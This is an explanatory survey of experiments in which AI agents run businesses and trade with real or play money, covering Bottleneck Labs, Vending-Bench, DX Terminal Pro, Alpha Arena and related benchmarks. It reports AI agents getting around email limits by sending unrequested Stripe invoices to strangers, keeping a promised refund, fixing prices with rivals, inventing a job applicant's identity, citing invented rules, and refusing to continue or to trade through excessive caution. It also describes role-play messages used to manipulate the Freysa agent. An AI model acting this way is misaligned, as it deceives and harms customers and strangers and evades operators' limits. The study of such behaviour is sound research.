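Almost all the invoices came from Quinn, which ran on Qwen 3.8. It had started a service that checks public code for faults, and it emailed free reports to the code's owners. When its email provider limited how much it could send, it bought a subscription from another provider, which soon blocked it. Quinn then noticed that Stripe emails invoices to customers on the seller's behalf, and it sent 50 invoices, worth $12,350 in total, for detailed checks that nobody had ordered. In its reasoning, Quinn considered whether this was too aggressive and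 concluded that an invoice was a legitimate way to follow up on a free report.

Hawk, running on Grok 4.5, sent the remaining $81 of invoices after finding the same way around its email limit. It had collected about 780 addresses from pages where job seekers advertise themselves on Hacker News, a technology forum, and it offered them a CV-rewriting service. One of the job seekers complained publicly of getting about three emails a day.

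The operator stopped Quinn when recipients wrote in about the spam, and stopped Hawk once it learned what Hawk was doing. The operator cancelled all the invoices and disabled the email accounts, but the strangers had already received the messages. The $300 limit on each agent's money could not prevent that.

Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the run, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. This does not fit well with the idea that a deadline and real money put agents under constant pressure. Sleeping may sometimes have been sensible, though, since an agent that has written to possible customers has to wait for replies.

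Nobody suggested to these agents that they use false invoices or paid testers. Claudius gave money away because people kept asking for it, whereas Quinn and Saul had an ambitious goal, no customers and very little time. Even a capable person might struggle to earn anything honestly under those conditions. Bottleneck Labs ran each model only once, so the results can't be used to rank Qwen, Grok and the others.

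### Raising money for charity

In AI Village, four agents had to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. Each had its own computer, and they shared a group chat. They worked for a few hours every weekday while the public watched online, and they raised about $2,000. *My pitch for the AI Village* quotes this figure from the project's creators. The article's writer had helped come up with the idea and was giving the project $100,000.

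The Village's task was very different from that of Bottleneck's start-ups, so the $2,000 does not show that its agents were far more successful. Charity donors do not need the agents to deliver anything, and some may have given because they liked watching. The fundraising also probably cost more than it brought in. The article puts the cost of running the four agents continuously at $400,000 a year, and says their first 64 days of work were equivalent to eight days of continuous running. That comes to nearly $9,000, though it includes a later project in which the agents organised a public event.

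The article describes agents whose plans usually failed because they did not recognise their own limits. They could not get a venue for the event in time, so they held it in a park, where 23 people came. The article does not mention spam or invented figures. The charitable goal may have encouraged better behaviour than an instruction to make money, but the models were also older and had an audience.

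### Businesses that exist only in software

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. Project Vend was meant to test whether the simulation's results would carry over to a real business. In the original version of the simulation (Backlund and Petersson, *Vending-Bench*, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. Another language model plays the suppliers, and a formula determines how many customers buy at each price.

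The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made more money on average than the one person who tried the task, but its results varied widely. Models forgot orders or assumed deliveries had arrived before they had, and some never recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, noticed that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. It then refused to continue. Another model threatened a supplier with "nuclear" legal action.

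An agent acting as chief executive in a real shop later used very similar language. When customers were waiting for refunds and Andon Labs' staff had not answered for half an hour, it filled its notes with announcements of a nuclear payment apocalypse. The simulation had shown quite accurately how a long-running agent can convince itself that it is in a crisis.

The simulation could not have shown the discounts, because its customers followed a formula and did not ask for any. Later versions included suppliers who overcharged and customers who demanded refunds. Several agents also ran competing machines in a contest. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and had persuaded its competitors to fix prices.

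The real shopkeepers behaved in almost the opposite way. According to etailment, Petersson has said that more ruthless models made more profit in tests, and he regards Luna's kindness to its staff as a good thing. Agents in the simulation were instructed to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, so the difference may come from the instructions or the model as much as from the real money.

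Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes a much smaller simulation. In each of two runs, an agent had to earn money or "die" when it ran out of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A second language model imitated the internet, the agent's mailbox and a bitcoin wallet. Neither agent earned anything. The agent with only 10,000 tokens left kept reminding itself to stay within the law. The other, with a million, gave a job site an invented name, birth date, address and work history.

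Both agents decided early that their world was simulated. When the experimenter added a sentence saying it was real, the agent became more suspicious. This makes it hard to know whether the second agent would have lied to a real employer. But in an earlier trial run, an agent had emailed the owners of several websites offering a $75 audit, which is close to what Quinn did with real email.

The most systematic of these simulations, *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026), covered a wider range of jobs. It tested eight models on 828 cases in which an agent managed investments, set wages, advised clients or did similar work. Each case had a rule the agent should not break, such as a minimum wage or a duty to disclose a fee. The pressure to break it came from the user's direct request, from someone else in the scenario, or only from the agent's own performance target.

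The models broke the rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions, depending on the model. When a target was the only pressure, the rate was still 10% to 30%. Direct requests raised the rate for six of the eight models, but not for the two safest, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4.

In one type of case, an investment agent had a limit on how much of a risky asset it could hold. None of the eight models exceeded the limit when the user asked them to, but two did so more than 90% of the time when the agent had a target for returns but no such request. Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 consecutive periods, with a target that either rose or stayed the same. Some agents that had obeyed the rules at first began to break them as the target rose.

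This resembles what happened at Bottleneck Labs, where the agents had only a goal and nobody asked them for anything improper. A test in which people make bad requests, as they did in most of Project Vend, could miss it.

### What appeared first in simulation

| Behaviour | In simulation | With real money | Where it appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving away money or goods | Not possible in the original Vending-Bench | Project Vend, the newsroom, other office machines | Real shops, 2025 |
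| Fabricating facts | Imagined deliveries in Vending-Bench, later a false refund promise and an invented job applicant | A false payment account, a nonexistent shopping tool, false records of orders | Simulation, early 2025 |
| Spamming | Unrequested offers of website audits in one trial run | Both Bottleneck Labs experiments | Probably real businesses, summer 2026 |
| Idling | An agent that declared its business closed | Seven start-ups that mostly slept | Simulation, early 2025 |
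| Colluding | Price-fixing between vending agents | No reported case | Simulation |

The entry for spamming is uncertain because two of the accounts are undated. Quinn was already at work by 10 August 2026. The computer in the survival simulation showed 31 August, but its clock was simulated, so that may not be the real date.

Agents trading with real money have had little chance to collude. Each of Andon Labs' agents ran the only AI shop in its building, and Bottleneck's seven agents sold different things. The nearest thing to collusion in a real shop is that Seymour habitually approved Claudius's requests, but that looks more like shared bad judgement than a plan.

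Simulations were good at finding faults that an agent can develop alone, such as forgetting an order or overreacting to a fee. Real businesses were better at showing what happens when an agent deals with other people, such as those who want a discount or want it to stop emailing them. In most cases, the difference was that the simulation had no people in it. Seventy journalists could also have persuaded an agent to give away imaginary snacks, but they might not have kept trying for three weeks without the chance of getting a real PlayStation.

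### Customers who enjoy the trick

The people who tested these shops hardest had nothing to lose by trying to fool Claudius. If a trick worked, the operator bore the cost and they had a good story. Andon Labs counted several attempts a day on most of its machines, and acknowledges that this may make the machines less realistic. It considers that worthwhile because it gets a great deal of safety testing from volunteers.

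The people who tricked agents in office shops used fairly realistic methods, since real fraudsters also forge documents and impersonate employees. But a thief would choose targets differently. A thief would be unlikely to spend hours talking about the Soviet Union to get a packet of crisps, but might put a lot of work into getting a MacBook for $5. A thief would also try to avoid attention. In the office shops, everyone could read the chat, so people learned from each other's successes, and colleagues sometimes stepped in. An employee stopped the onion contract, and a customer warned the happy-hour agent about its finances. A company whose agent deals with strangers one at a time would get no such help. Results from office shops therefore probably overstate how often people attempt small tricks, and may understate the damage that a serious fraud could do.

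People who try to trick an agent for fun also lose interest, while someone who makes a living from fraud would continue as long as it was profitable. Anthropic turned to the journalists partly because its own employees had grown bored, and the shop's results had been improving in the meantime.

Honest customers test whether an agent can provide ordinary service, because they want the right goods on time and lose money if they pay into an account that does not exist. In Project Deal, where Anthropic's employees let agents trade their belongings, a bad bargain left the owner worse off. Customers who are only joking around are a weaker test, since someone who gets a free fish has no reason to complain about late delivery. The *Fortune* staff spent part of their time trying to break Vendo, but they noticed its lost orders because they needed the items for an event.

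Andon Market comes closest to serving an ordinary public. Andon Labs guarantees the employees' wages whatever Luna decides, so they have less at stake than it might seem. Customers can leave. When a reporter from *IEEE Spectrum* spoke to a clerk there about an hour into his shift, two people had come in, and they had taken some free pins and stickers without buying anything.

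## What do agents do with real capital in a market?

An agent in a busy market can nearly always find someone to trade with, while an agent that runs a shop may wait all day for a customer. The trading agent can also lose money without anyone fooling it, by trading too often or taking positions that are too large. The most thoroughly documented experiment on agents trading with real capital is DX Terminal Pro, which Barton and colleagues ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026.

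### One model in 3,505 vaults

Users deposited real ether in 3,505 vaults, with one agent per vault and one vault per crypto wallet. All the agents ran on Qwen3-235B and could trade only twelve memecoins, which are tokens with no business or income behind them. Each swap cost 2.3%, with 2% going to the protocol and 0.3% to the people who supplied the market's funds, so an agent that bought a token needed its price to rise about 4.8% to break even when selling.

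The rules periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and gave its holders compensation linked to the leading token. DXRG, the laboratory behind the experiment, advertised this to users with the words "You're never completely out."

Over the 21 days, the harness called the model 7.5 million times. About 300,000 of those calls, or 4%, led to an action on the blockchain. Trading volume was about $20 million, an average of roughly $67 per action.

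### From the user's settings to a finished trade

Users could not place trades themselves, though a written instruction such as "buy now" came close to doing so. They set five sliders from 1 to 5 for how often to trade, how much risk to take, how much to spend at a time, how long to hold and how widely to spread the money. They could also write strategies in plain language and give each one a priority and an expiry date.

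A user might set both trading activity and holding style to 4 and add a high-priority strategy to sell half of any token that gains 40%. The vault's contracts store these settings on the blockchain, which leaves a public record of what the user asked for.

About every five minutes, the harness reads the settings and builds a new prompt containing each token's price, volume and number of holders, the vault's balances, and the agent's recent actions. Because both sliders are high, it adds an instruction to look for purchases actively but hold them patiently. The prompt ranks the instructions, with hard limits first, then high-priority strategies, medium-priority strategies, sliders and finally low-priority suggestions.

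The model must respond with exactly one action, either buying, selling, or recording an observation without trading. If a token has gained 45%, the agent should sell half of it. Software outside the model then checks that the token is on the permitted list, that the vault holds enough of it and that the sale would not move the price too far. If the order passes, the software submits it and the vault swaps the tokens for ether. If it fails, nothing reaches the blockchain and the agent can try again at the next call. The system logs every step, so researchers can tell whether a bad trade began with the user's instructions, the prompt or the model.

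### Rules that nobody wrote

Barton and colleagues went through 24 versions of the prompt in the three weeks before launch. They ran groups of about 2,000 test agents and replayed 3,000 saved situations with different prompts. They also had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify the reasons agents gave in 4,900 reasoning samples. Most of the failures they report come from this period.

| Failure before launch | Before the fix | After the fix |
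|---|---|---|
| Citing invented rules | 57% of decisions to sell | 3% |
| Declining to trade mainly because of fees | 32.5% of decisions not to trade | Under 10% |
| Misreading the elimination rule | 42.9% of ether invested | 78.0% |
| Treating rough numbers as fixed rules | The most active setting traded less than the middle one | More active settings traded more |

Agents justified sales by citing rules such as "Rule A" that appeared nowhere in their instructions. This happened partly because agents could read their earlier decisions in memory and treat them as precedents. The revised prompt stated that past decisions showed what the agent had done, not what it should do, and banned invented rules and thresholds.

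The fee problem depended heavily on where the prompt mentioned the fee. Moving one sentence about the 2.3% fee from the prompt's eighth paragraph to its first raised the share of reasoning samples that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%. The researchers reduced the excessive caution by stating the fee alongside the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%.

The elimination rule caused panic selling during testing. When a token called DOGPANTS was about to be eliminated and its price was crashing, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, even though holders would be compensated and might have done better by waiting. The researchers rewrote the prompt to explain the compensation before showing the crash.

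The researchers suggested how often an agent at each activity level should do nothing. They meant this as loose guidance, but the agents treated the figures as targets. Agents at the highest activity setting then traded in 8.3% of calls, compared with 10.7% at the middle setting. Some agents also treated an instruction to put "up to 33%" into a token as a target, and kept trading to get back to exactly a third.

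These figures describe what the agents wrote about their decisions, which may differ from what caused them. A prompt that forbids citing invented rules could also lead a model to stop mentioning them while still acting on them. Fabrication also continued after launch. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents fabricated something in 13.3% of live trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later. The rate for decisions not to trade stayed between 41% and 54%. The 3% figure covered only sales, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the tests before launch evidently made the problem look closer to solved than it was.

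### The rush into FEET

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour, with purchases peaking at 441 a minute. The agents could not message each other, but they all ran on the same model and read the same market data, and every purchase made FEET look more popular to the agents that came next. Agents also sold together. In the largest sell-off, they made 438 sales of POOPCOIN, typically 9.5 seconds apart.

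Barton and colleagues do not claim to know how much of this came from the shared model and prompt, and how much from speculators' ordinary tendency to chase whatever is rising. Some of their other evidence for herding is weaker. They counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. But the whole market averaged about 100 actions every ten minutes, so a popular token could reach that threshold in ordinary trading. The agents' holdings also became more alike. Of all the tokens held by either of two vaults, the average share held by both rose from 30% to 47%. The eliminations would have raised this figure anyway, because they left fewer tokens to choose from.

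Almost 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it. Different sliders, strategies and existing holdings were enough to make copies of one model trade in opposite directions.

### A 99.9% success rate and a median loss of half

The first paper on DX Terminal Pro reports "99.9% settlement success" for orders that had passed the software's checks and gone to the blockchain. The figure, which comes from the laboratory's internal records, excludes malformed answers and impossible trades that the software rejected. A terrible trade also counts as a success if the swap goes through, so the figure doesn't measure how well the agents did.

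The follow-up paper reports that the median vault returned 49% of what its user had put in, and that 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Yet users overall withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited (4,589 of 4,984). The median could be this far below the overall share if a few vaults won much of what the others lost, or if large depositors took out ether that their agents had never spent.

Users who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who just asked the agent to pick winners. Of the 87 owners who set up their agents without using the chat, 41% (about 36 people) made a profit. This doesn't show that avoiding the chat helped, because the numbers are small and owners who fill in their settings carefully may also choose better strategies.

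### What the real money added

Barton and colleagues had found and mostly fixed the failures before launch, and their 2025 play-money market had already shown herding. Agents in that market created 5,777 tokens, and a few attracted crowds while most drew little interest. Whether the laboratory needed real money is therefore a reasonable question.

The researchers say the live run extended the earlier findings and added real execution, real instructions from users, public settlement, feedback from a live market, and weeks of operation under a fixed harness. They acknowledge that their best evidence about causes comes from the controlled comparisons before launch, and treat the live results on herding and profits as observations.

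Only some items on this list required real money. In a play-money market, an operator can also leave a harness unchanged for three weeks, and agents' trades still move prices. The strongest argument for real money is that users had to decide how much risk to take with their own ether. Holt and Laury's subjects became more cautious with large prizes only when the prizes were real, so instructions written for play money could misrepresent the risks users would take with real money. But the two DX markets had different tokens and rules, so comparing them could not show how real money affected users' choices.

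There is even less reason to think that real money directly affected the agents' behavior, because the published prompt excerpts list balances, prices and fees but include no statement that the money is real.

The laboratory's next system could have provided a better comparison. From June 2026, its users set up several hundred agents to trade on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. Most accounts held an imaginary $10,000, but six of the 19 users also traded with real money, and the system recorded 5,035 real-money trades. Barton and colleagues treated all the agents as a single population, so their paper doesn't show whether users or agents behaved differently when the money was real.

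### Five times the stake, whatever the weather

The new agents traded perpetual futures, which are contracts for betting on whether a price will rise or fall. Traders can use leverage to take a position larger than their stake. At five times leverage, someone betting on a rise loses 5% of their stake if the price falls 1%. If losses nearly use up the stake, the exchange closes the position, which is called liquidation.

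The agents used a median leverage of five times in both calm and volatile markets, although a careful trader would use less when prices are volatile. Their risk slider affected leverage much more than market conditions did. The researchers had hoped that agents would take more care if they first worked out how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents that stated this distance were liquidated in 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.2% for those that didn't, probably because agents planning aggressive trades were more likely to mention it. The calculation didn't lead them to take smaller positions.

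Agents also acted on outdated instructions. One opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. In DX Terminal Pro, the sliders had mostly overridden insistent written instructions, but in the new system a strategy that called for frequent trading could override the slider for trading frequency.

Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, while a sample of human traders on the same exchange made money on 50%. The humans came from a leaderboard, so they may have been better than typical traders. But the agents had an advantage too, since most of them made simulated trades and never had to accept a worse price than the one they saw.

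### Alpha Arena

Nof1 also used Hyperliquid for the first season of Alpha Arena, which ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Each of the six models had $10,000 to bet on whether six cryptocurrencies would rise or fall. They all received the same prompt, saw prices and other numbers but no news, and had no record of their past decisions beyond their open positions. The harness called each model every two or three minutes with instructions to make as much money as possible.

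In one trade described by Nof1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a $10,259 account and bought bitcoin contracts worth about $67,000. A fall of less than 4% in bitcoin's price would have liquidated the position. Claude chose a price to take its profit at and kept to that plan through 443 consecutive calls over almost 16 hours. Bitcoin rose by less than 3%, the position closed automatically, and Claude made about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of its account.

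The final balances below come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which quotes Nof1's founder. The trading styles are Nof1's observations, some from trial runs before the season.

| Model | Final balance | Trading style |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | Took the largest positions and reported the most confidence |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | Let prices move a long way before closing a position |
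| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | Hardly ever bet on falling prices |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | Traded most often |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | Usually traded least and held positions longest |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | Often bet on falling prices and reported the least confidence |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports a 63% loss for GPT-5, slightly worse than the 59% implied by ForkLog's figure.

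The ranking changed a lot during the season. DeepSeek was at one point up more than $13,000, then lost nearly all of that gain. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated traders that made random choices with similar leverage, and about 10% of them matched the best model's mid-season result. Among six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do so is about 47%, so a large mid-season lead is weak evidence of skill. Nof1 itself warned that the season was too short to name a best model. Barton and colleagues later gave three leading models the same 416 recorded situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions.

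Nof1's trial runs had some of the same problems as DX Terminal Pro. Several models misread lists of prices that ran from newest to oldest, even when the prompt explained the order. Fees were also a problem, but while DX Terminal Pro's agents became reluctant to trade, Nof1's models traded so often for tiny gains that fees wiped out their profits. In one version of the harness, an agent could hold at most three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash complained about the limit in its reasoning, submitted a meaningless change of plan, then went back to holding.

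The next contest, Season 1.5, moved to American technology stocks. Eight models traded in four two-week competitions, each starting every competition with $10,000. In one, they could see how their rivals were doing, and others called for defensive trading or high leverage. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), the models lost about a third of the money overall, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* quotes the founder's announcement that Grok 4.20 made money in all four competitions, with an average gain of 12%. The other seven models therefore had two profitable results out of 28.

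Trading styles differed here too. In the competition where models could see their rivals' results, Grok traded 158 times and Qwen 1,418 times. Smaller contests have had similarly poor results. The median model made money in only two of the 11 arenas that one blogger tracked. In May 2026, Nof1 was preparing a second season with web search and more time for the models to think, but its founder, Jay Azhang, said that language models "can't really make money by themselves".

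### Live prices and imaginary money

When a trading agent is tested on old prices, the model's training data may include what happened next. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Sury) describes research in which very high returns on historical data fell by half or more once the test moved past the model's training cutoff. Paper trading at live prices avoids this problem because future prices can't be in the training data.

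*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent Market Arena, a live benchmark that ran four agent designs on several models. Each agent decided once a day whether to buy, sell or hold Tesla, bitcoin, ether or a biotechnology stock. After two months, the agent's design had affected results more than the model had. One agent gained 40.8% on Tesla, while buying and holding the stock gained 46.9%. Qian and colleagues still count the agent's result as better because its returns were steadier.

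Their formula multiplies the day's percentage change in price by 1 for a purchase, −1 for a sale and 0 for a hold. It has no term for fees, so an agent could reverse its position every day at no cost. As printed, it gives a return of zero on any day the agent holds, even if the agent owns a stock that rose that day.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models for 50 days on American stocks and on Polymarket, where people bet on events. Models that scored well on a popular general leaderboard didn't necessarily trade well. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TraderBench* that waiting 50 days for each round makes it hard to test improvements quickly, so they used historical prices and added random noise or false signals aimed at common trading strategies. Seven of their 12 models scored almost the same in every condition, apparently because they hardly traded, which makes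 an agent difficult to trick but not much use as a trader. Gemma3-27B traded actively and had the best score on clean prices, 62.7 out of 100, but fell to 34.2 when the researchers added noise.

CAIA (2025) tested whether models could answer questions about crypto markets, where much of the information is misleading. The benchmark graded answers and did not track an account from day to day, so it is useful mainly as a record of an earlier approach.

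A good return on paper may not reflect skill at choosing investments. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* summarises a test in which Tsinghua University researchers hid the identities of Chinese companies from ten models. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% while the market index gained 36.9%. But after the researchers removed the effect of broad investment styles, stock selection had added only 0.2% for the best model and lost money for the other nine. Alpha Arena reported no such breakdown for its winners, and using real money does not remove the need for one.

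### Calm traders in the laboratory

Economists have long studied bubbles by letting people trade an asset whose true value they know. If an asset will pay out $10 in total, it isn't worth $15 to anyone who plans to keep it, but people often pay that much because they hope to sell it for $20 before the price collapses. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language models into such a market, using either copies of one model or several different models. The models generally traded close to the asset's true value and produced only small bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's.

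This seems to conflict with 1,544 agents rushing into FEET, but the difference between the assets may explain it. A memecoin makes no payments, so an agent can't calculate what it is worth and has to rely on information such as recent prices and the number of buyers. The lack of variety could then become dangerous, because agents that respond similarly to the same information will tend to buy together. Neither experiment tested this explanation. A researcher could test it without real money by giving the same agents first an asset with known payments and then one that makes no payments.

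### What an imaginary order leaves out

Paper trading assumes that the agent can buy at the displayed price. Many blockchain markets set the price with a formula, so each purchase raises it. In the simplest version, a pool holds some ether and some tokens, and every trade must leave the product of the two amounts unchanged. If a pool holds 100 ether and 1,000 tokens, the displayed price is 0.1 ether per token. A buyer who puts in 10 ether raises the pool to 110 ether, so it must keep about 909 tokens. The buyer gets about 91 tokens at an average of 0.11 ether each, which is 10% above the displayed price, and the displayed price for the next buyer is 21% higher than before the trade.

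Suppose that a hundred agents each spend 0.1 ether in the same pool. Each purchase moves the price by only about 0.2%, but the last agent pays about 21% more than the first. In paper trading that ignores price impact, all hundred could buy at the original price. Yu and colleagues assume that their agents' trades have a negligible effect on prices, which is reasonable for one agent buying Nvidia shares but would be a poor assumption for thousands of copies of a model buying the same memecoin. A play-money market can capture this effect if the agents trade with one another.

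Orders can also fail, sometimes because of software faults that occur whether or not the money is real. In Barton and colleagues' later system, where most accounts were on paper, over two days an error left 24 of 35 new positions without their automatic exit orders. Other failures depend on the market, such as when the price moves before an order arrives. The paper accounts always traded at the current price, paid nothing to keep a position open, and liquidated losing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have.

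The hardest thing to simulate is a trader who studies the agent and profits from its habits. Yuan and colleagues' false signals were fixed, but a real opponent could change tactics when the first trick failed. Real money does not guarantee such opponents. DX Terminal Pro kept human traders out of its market. Alpha Arena let anyone trade against its models and published their exit plans during the season, but Nof1 gives no example of anyone exploiting them. With only $10,000 in each account, doing so may not have been worth the effort.

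## What besides the stakes could explain the results?

The median vault in DX Terminal Pro lost about half of its user's money, but this may not show how agents behave with real capital. The users were crypto enthusiasts, all the agents shared one prompt, and the rules may have rewarded people for trading a lot. Each of these is a possible confound, a factor that varies together with the stakes and could explain the result instead. Some confounds make an agent look weaker than it is and others make it look stronger, so we can't assume they cancel out.

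### Who chooses to pay

To enter DX Terminal Pro, people needed an NFT (a unique blockchain token) from the laboratory's earlier play-money game. DXRG (2026) advertised the experiment as a new way to launch memecoins, in which the surviving token would open to public trading at the end. MEXC's *DX Terminal Pro Review* (2026) describes one group of users as traders who wanted early access to that token. Such people probably tolerate more risk than ordinary savers, and their instructions would push any agent towards larger bets. Readers should check how the operator recruited people and whether the report describes their trading experience.

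Differences between participants can also look like differences in how well the model works. Vaults with strategies mainly in Chinese were more profitable than those with strategies mainly in English. Barton and colleagues first suspected that Qwen, a Chinese model, understood Chinese instructions better. They don't treat this as the only explanation, because the two groups also differed in how active they were and how specific their instructions were.

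The same sum matters more to some people than to others. Users deposited an average of 1.4 ether per vault, or about $2,700 at the ether price in OpenSea's *DX Terminal Pro*, a page from shortly before the launch. That might be two months' rent for one user and a minor expense for another. If most participants are wealthy, the experiment will underestimate how strongly people react to a painful loss, and readers won't be able to detect this from a report that gives only dollar amounts.

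Others pay because they enjoy taking part. According to *Tricking an AI Out of $50,000*, people sent Freysa messages such as "hi" when a message cost about $10. Nobody could have expected these messages to release the prize, but they count among the 481 failures and so make the agent look harder to persuade. The desire for fame can make an agent look easier to persuade, because an attacker who wants an audience may put in more effort than the prize justifies. If the operator publishes the transcripts, readers can see how many attempts were serious.

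### More accounts than people

DX Terminal Pro allowed one vault per crypto wallet, but one person can have many wallets. Bankless reported that buyers could originally get any number of the entry NFTs. By early 2026, OpenSea listed 36,647 of them with 6,480 owners, an average of more than five each. The cheapest then cost about $25. Someone who wanted a second vault could presumably have moved a spare NFT to a new wallet.

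Barton and colleagues thank "the 3,505 users", which counts each vault as a separate person. If some people ran ten vaults with similar instructions, the experiment had fewer than 3,505 independent participants, and the vaults' coordinated trades would look like herding by agents. The usual signs that one person runs several vaults are deposits from a common source and identical strategies.

An entry fee makes extra accounts more expensive. dev.fun, which runs an arena where agents play poker, charges one partly for this reason, but it also gives people with an invite code enough money to cover the fee. Its rule that winners must link their agent to an account on X, the social network, probably discourages extra accounts more than the fee does.

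Separate people can cooperate too. In DX Terminal Pro, anyone holding a token close to elimination had a reason to persuade other users to have their agents buy it, which would raise its market value. No source reports such a campaign, but one would have made the agents seem to favor the token more than they did. The public record would show many users changing their instructions shortly before the purchases.

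The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Gameplay Rules* for an online game contest address the same problems. They allow one account per person and forbid losing on purpose. They also keep players' usernames hidden during games, which makes it harder for friends to help each other, though friends can still coordinate outside the game.

### Copied strategies and machine-written messages

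DXRG told users that everyone's strategies would be visible on the blockchain. Copying them would have taken little work. SkillsCat's *DX Terminal Pro*, a third-party set of instructions for AI assistants, explains how to download the leaderboard and then request the strategies and the agent's reasoning for a given vault.

Users copying a popular strategy could also have caused the rush into FEET, besides the model and prompt that their agents shared. If hundreds of users had done this, their agents might have bought FEET together even on different models. The rush came on the third day, which left little time for copying. The researchers could check by comparing the strategies of vaults that bought FEET with those of vaults that didn't.

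The SkillsCat instructions also explain how an assistant can add strategies to a vault. Nothing shows that many people used them, but if a user did, one language model would have been instructing another, and the resulting behaviour would be weak evidence of how people manage an agent.

Belotti and colleagues tested how well this kind of outsourcing pays in ordinary economics experiments. They assumed a payment of 25 cents per correct answer, or at most $5 for a batch of twenty questions. After paying to run the model, a participant would have earned between $2.66 and $3.92 per batch, depending on which of the 23 models they used. They would only have had to paste in a screenshot and copy out the answer. Choosing the best model for each task would have raised accuracy from 82.5% to 93.1%.

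Someone about to pay $400 for a single message has far more reason to ask a model for help writing it than an unpaid volunteer does. If paying attackers use models and volunteers don't, a comparison between them will partly measure the effect of the models' help, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that money makes people more inventive. Large numbers of polished messages with the same structure and small variations are a warning sign of model use, but people also write that way when they reuse a template.

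The Max Planck rules ban bots and AI-written messages. The ban is hard to enforce over the internet, and it may be a mistake in a security test because real fraudsters use language models. A journalist at *Fortune* also used one when he or she had Claude forge a letter from a hotel. An operator who wants a realistic attack should probably allow AI tools and ask participants to record what they used.

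### Rewards that change the game

Freysa's fee rose with every message, so players who paid more also faced a larger prize, had more publicity around them and could study more failed attempts. Each message raised the next fee by 0.78% and added 70% of its own fee to the pool, so every extra dollar on the fee came with about $90 more in the pool (0.70 / 0.0078 ≈ 90). Because the fee and prize moved together almost exactly, no statistical analysis of a single game can separate their effects. If late messages were cleverer than early ones, an observer could easily credit the higher fee for an improvement that came from the prize or from old transcripts. The same problem arises in any contest where the price depends on the number of earlier attempts.

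A consolation payout can attract people who have no plan to persuade the agent. Freysa's first game would have given 10% of the pool to the last sender if time had run out, and The Block reports that the later games had similar fallback rules. People competing to be last would send many short messages near the deadline, which would inflate the number of failed attacks and make the agent look more secure. The sources disagree about whether this could have happened in the first game, which ended at message 482. Starlog says the timer would have started only after 1,500 messages, but ForkLog, reporting during the game, put the start at message 150. If ForkLog was right, some of the messages after that point may have come from people trying to be last.

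Tradable tokens can matter even more. According to Plisio, players got back about 15% of each fee in FAI, the project's token. FAI's price hit its recorded low of $0.00001267 the day after the game began and peaked at $0.08 six weeks later. A player who paid $10 for a failed message and received $1.50 of FAI at the lowest price would have had about 118,000 tokens, worth roughly $9,500 at the peak. Hardly anyone can have timed it so well, but a player who expected the token to rise had a reason to send messages whether or not they worked.

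In DX Terminal Pro, the reward may have encouraged trading regardless of profit. MEXC reports that participants could claim up to 75 million tokens after the event, with 80% of the weight on how much their vault had traded. Each token had a supply of one billion, so this was 7.5% of the supply if the payout was in the surviving token. A user who expected this reward could sensibly have told an agent to trade constantly, even at a cost of 2.3% per swap, and the resulting losses would be weak evidence of the agent's judgement. MEXC gives the number of competing tokens as sixteen, when there were twelve, and does not report when users learned of the formula. If DXRG announced it only at the end, it could not have affected anyone's trading.

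### A different prompt or a different memory

Operators tend to prepare more carefully when an agent will handle real money, which can make the agent seem more capable in the real test than in a simulation. Barton and colleagues measured how often a model correctly constructed a simple exchange of tokens. Moving from Claude 4 to Claude 4.6 cut the failure rate from 13% to 4%, and improving the harness then cut it to 0.1%. Someone who compared the old model in the original harness with the new model in the improved one would give the model far too much credit. A fair comparison needs the full prompt and list of tools for each condition, since even moving a sentence within the prompt changed how DX Terminal Pro's agents reasoned.

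An asset's name can also affect whether an agent chooses it. In another test, MEMEbench, the same laboratory reconstructed trading situations and rotated 383 token names through them across 18,560 model calls. The models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, although they sometimes cited market data as the reason. DXRG's play-money and real-money markets had different tokens, so a comparison between them would include this bias.

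Memory creates a different problem when one agent deals with many people. Starlog says that Freysa's model saw at least ten earlier user messages along with each new one. A series of refusals might have made the next refusal more likely, or one player's failed story might have made another player's more likely to succeed. Plisio attributes the second game's result to this weakness, saying that the winner filled the conversation with role-play until the model treated it as new instructions. The Block says only that the second win resembled the first. Either way, the messages were not independent trials, so one success in 482 is a poor estimate of the chance that a message would work on a fresh copy of the agent. When reading such an experiment, it helps to check whether the harness clears the memory between participants.

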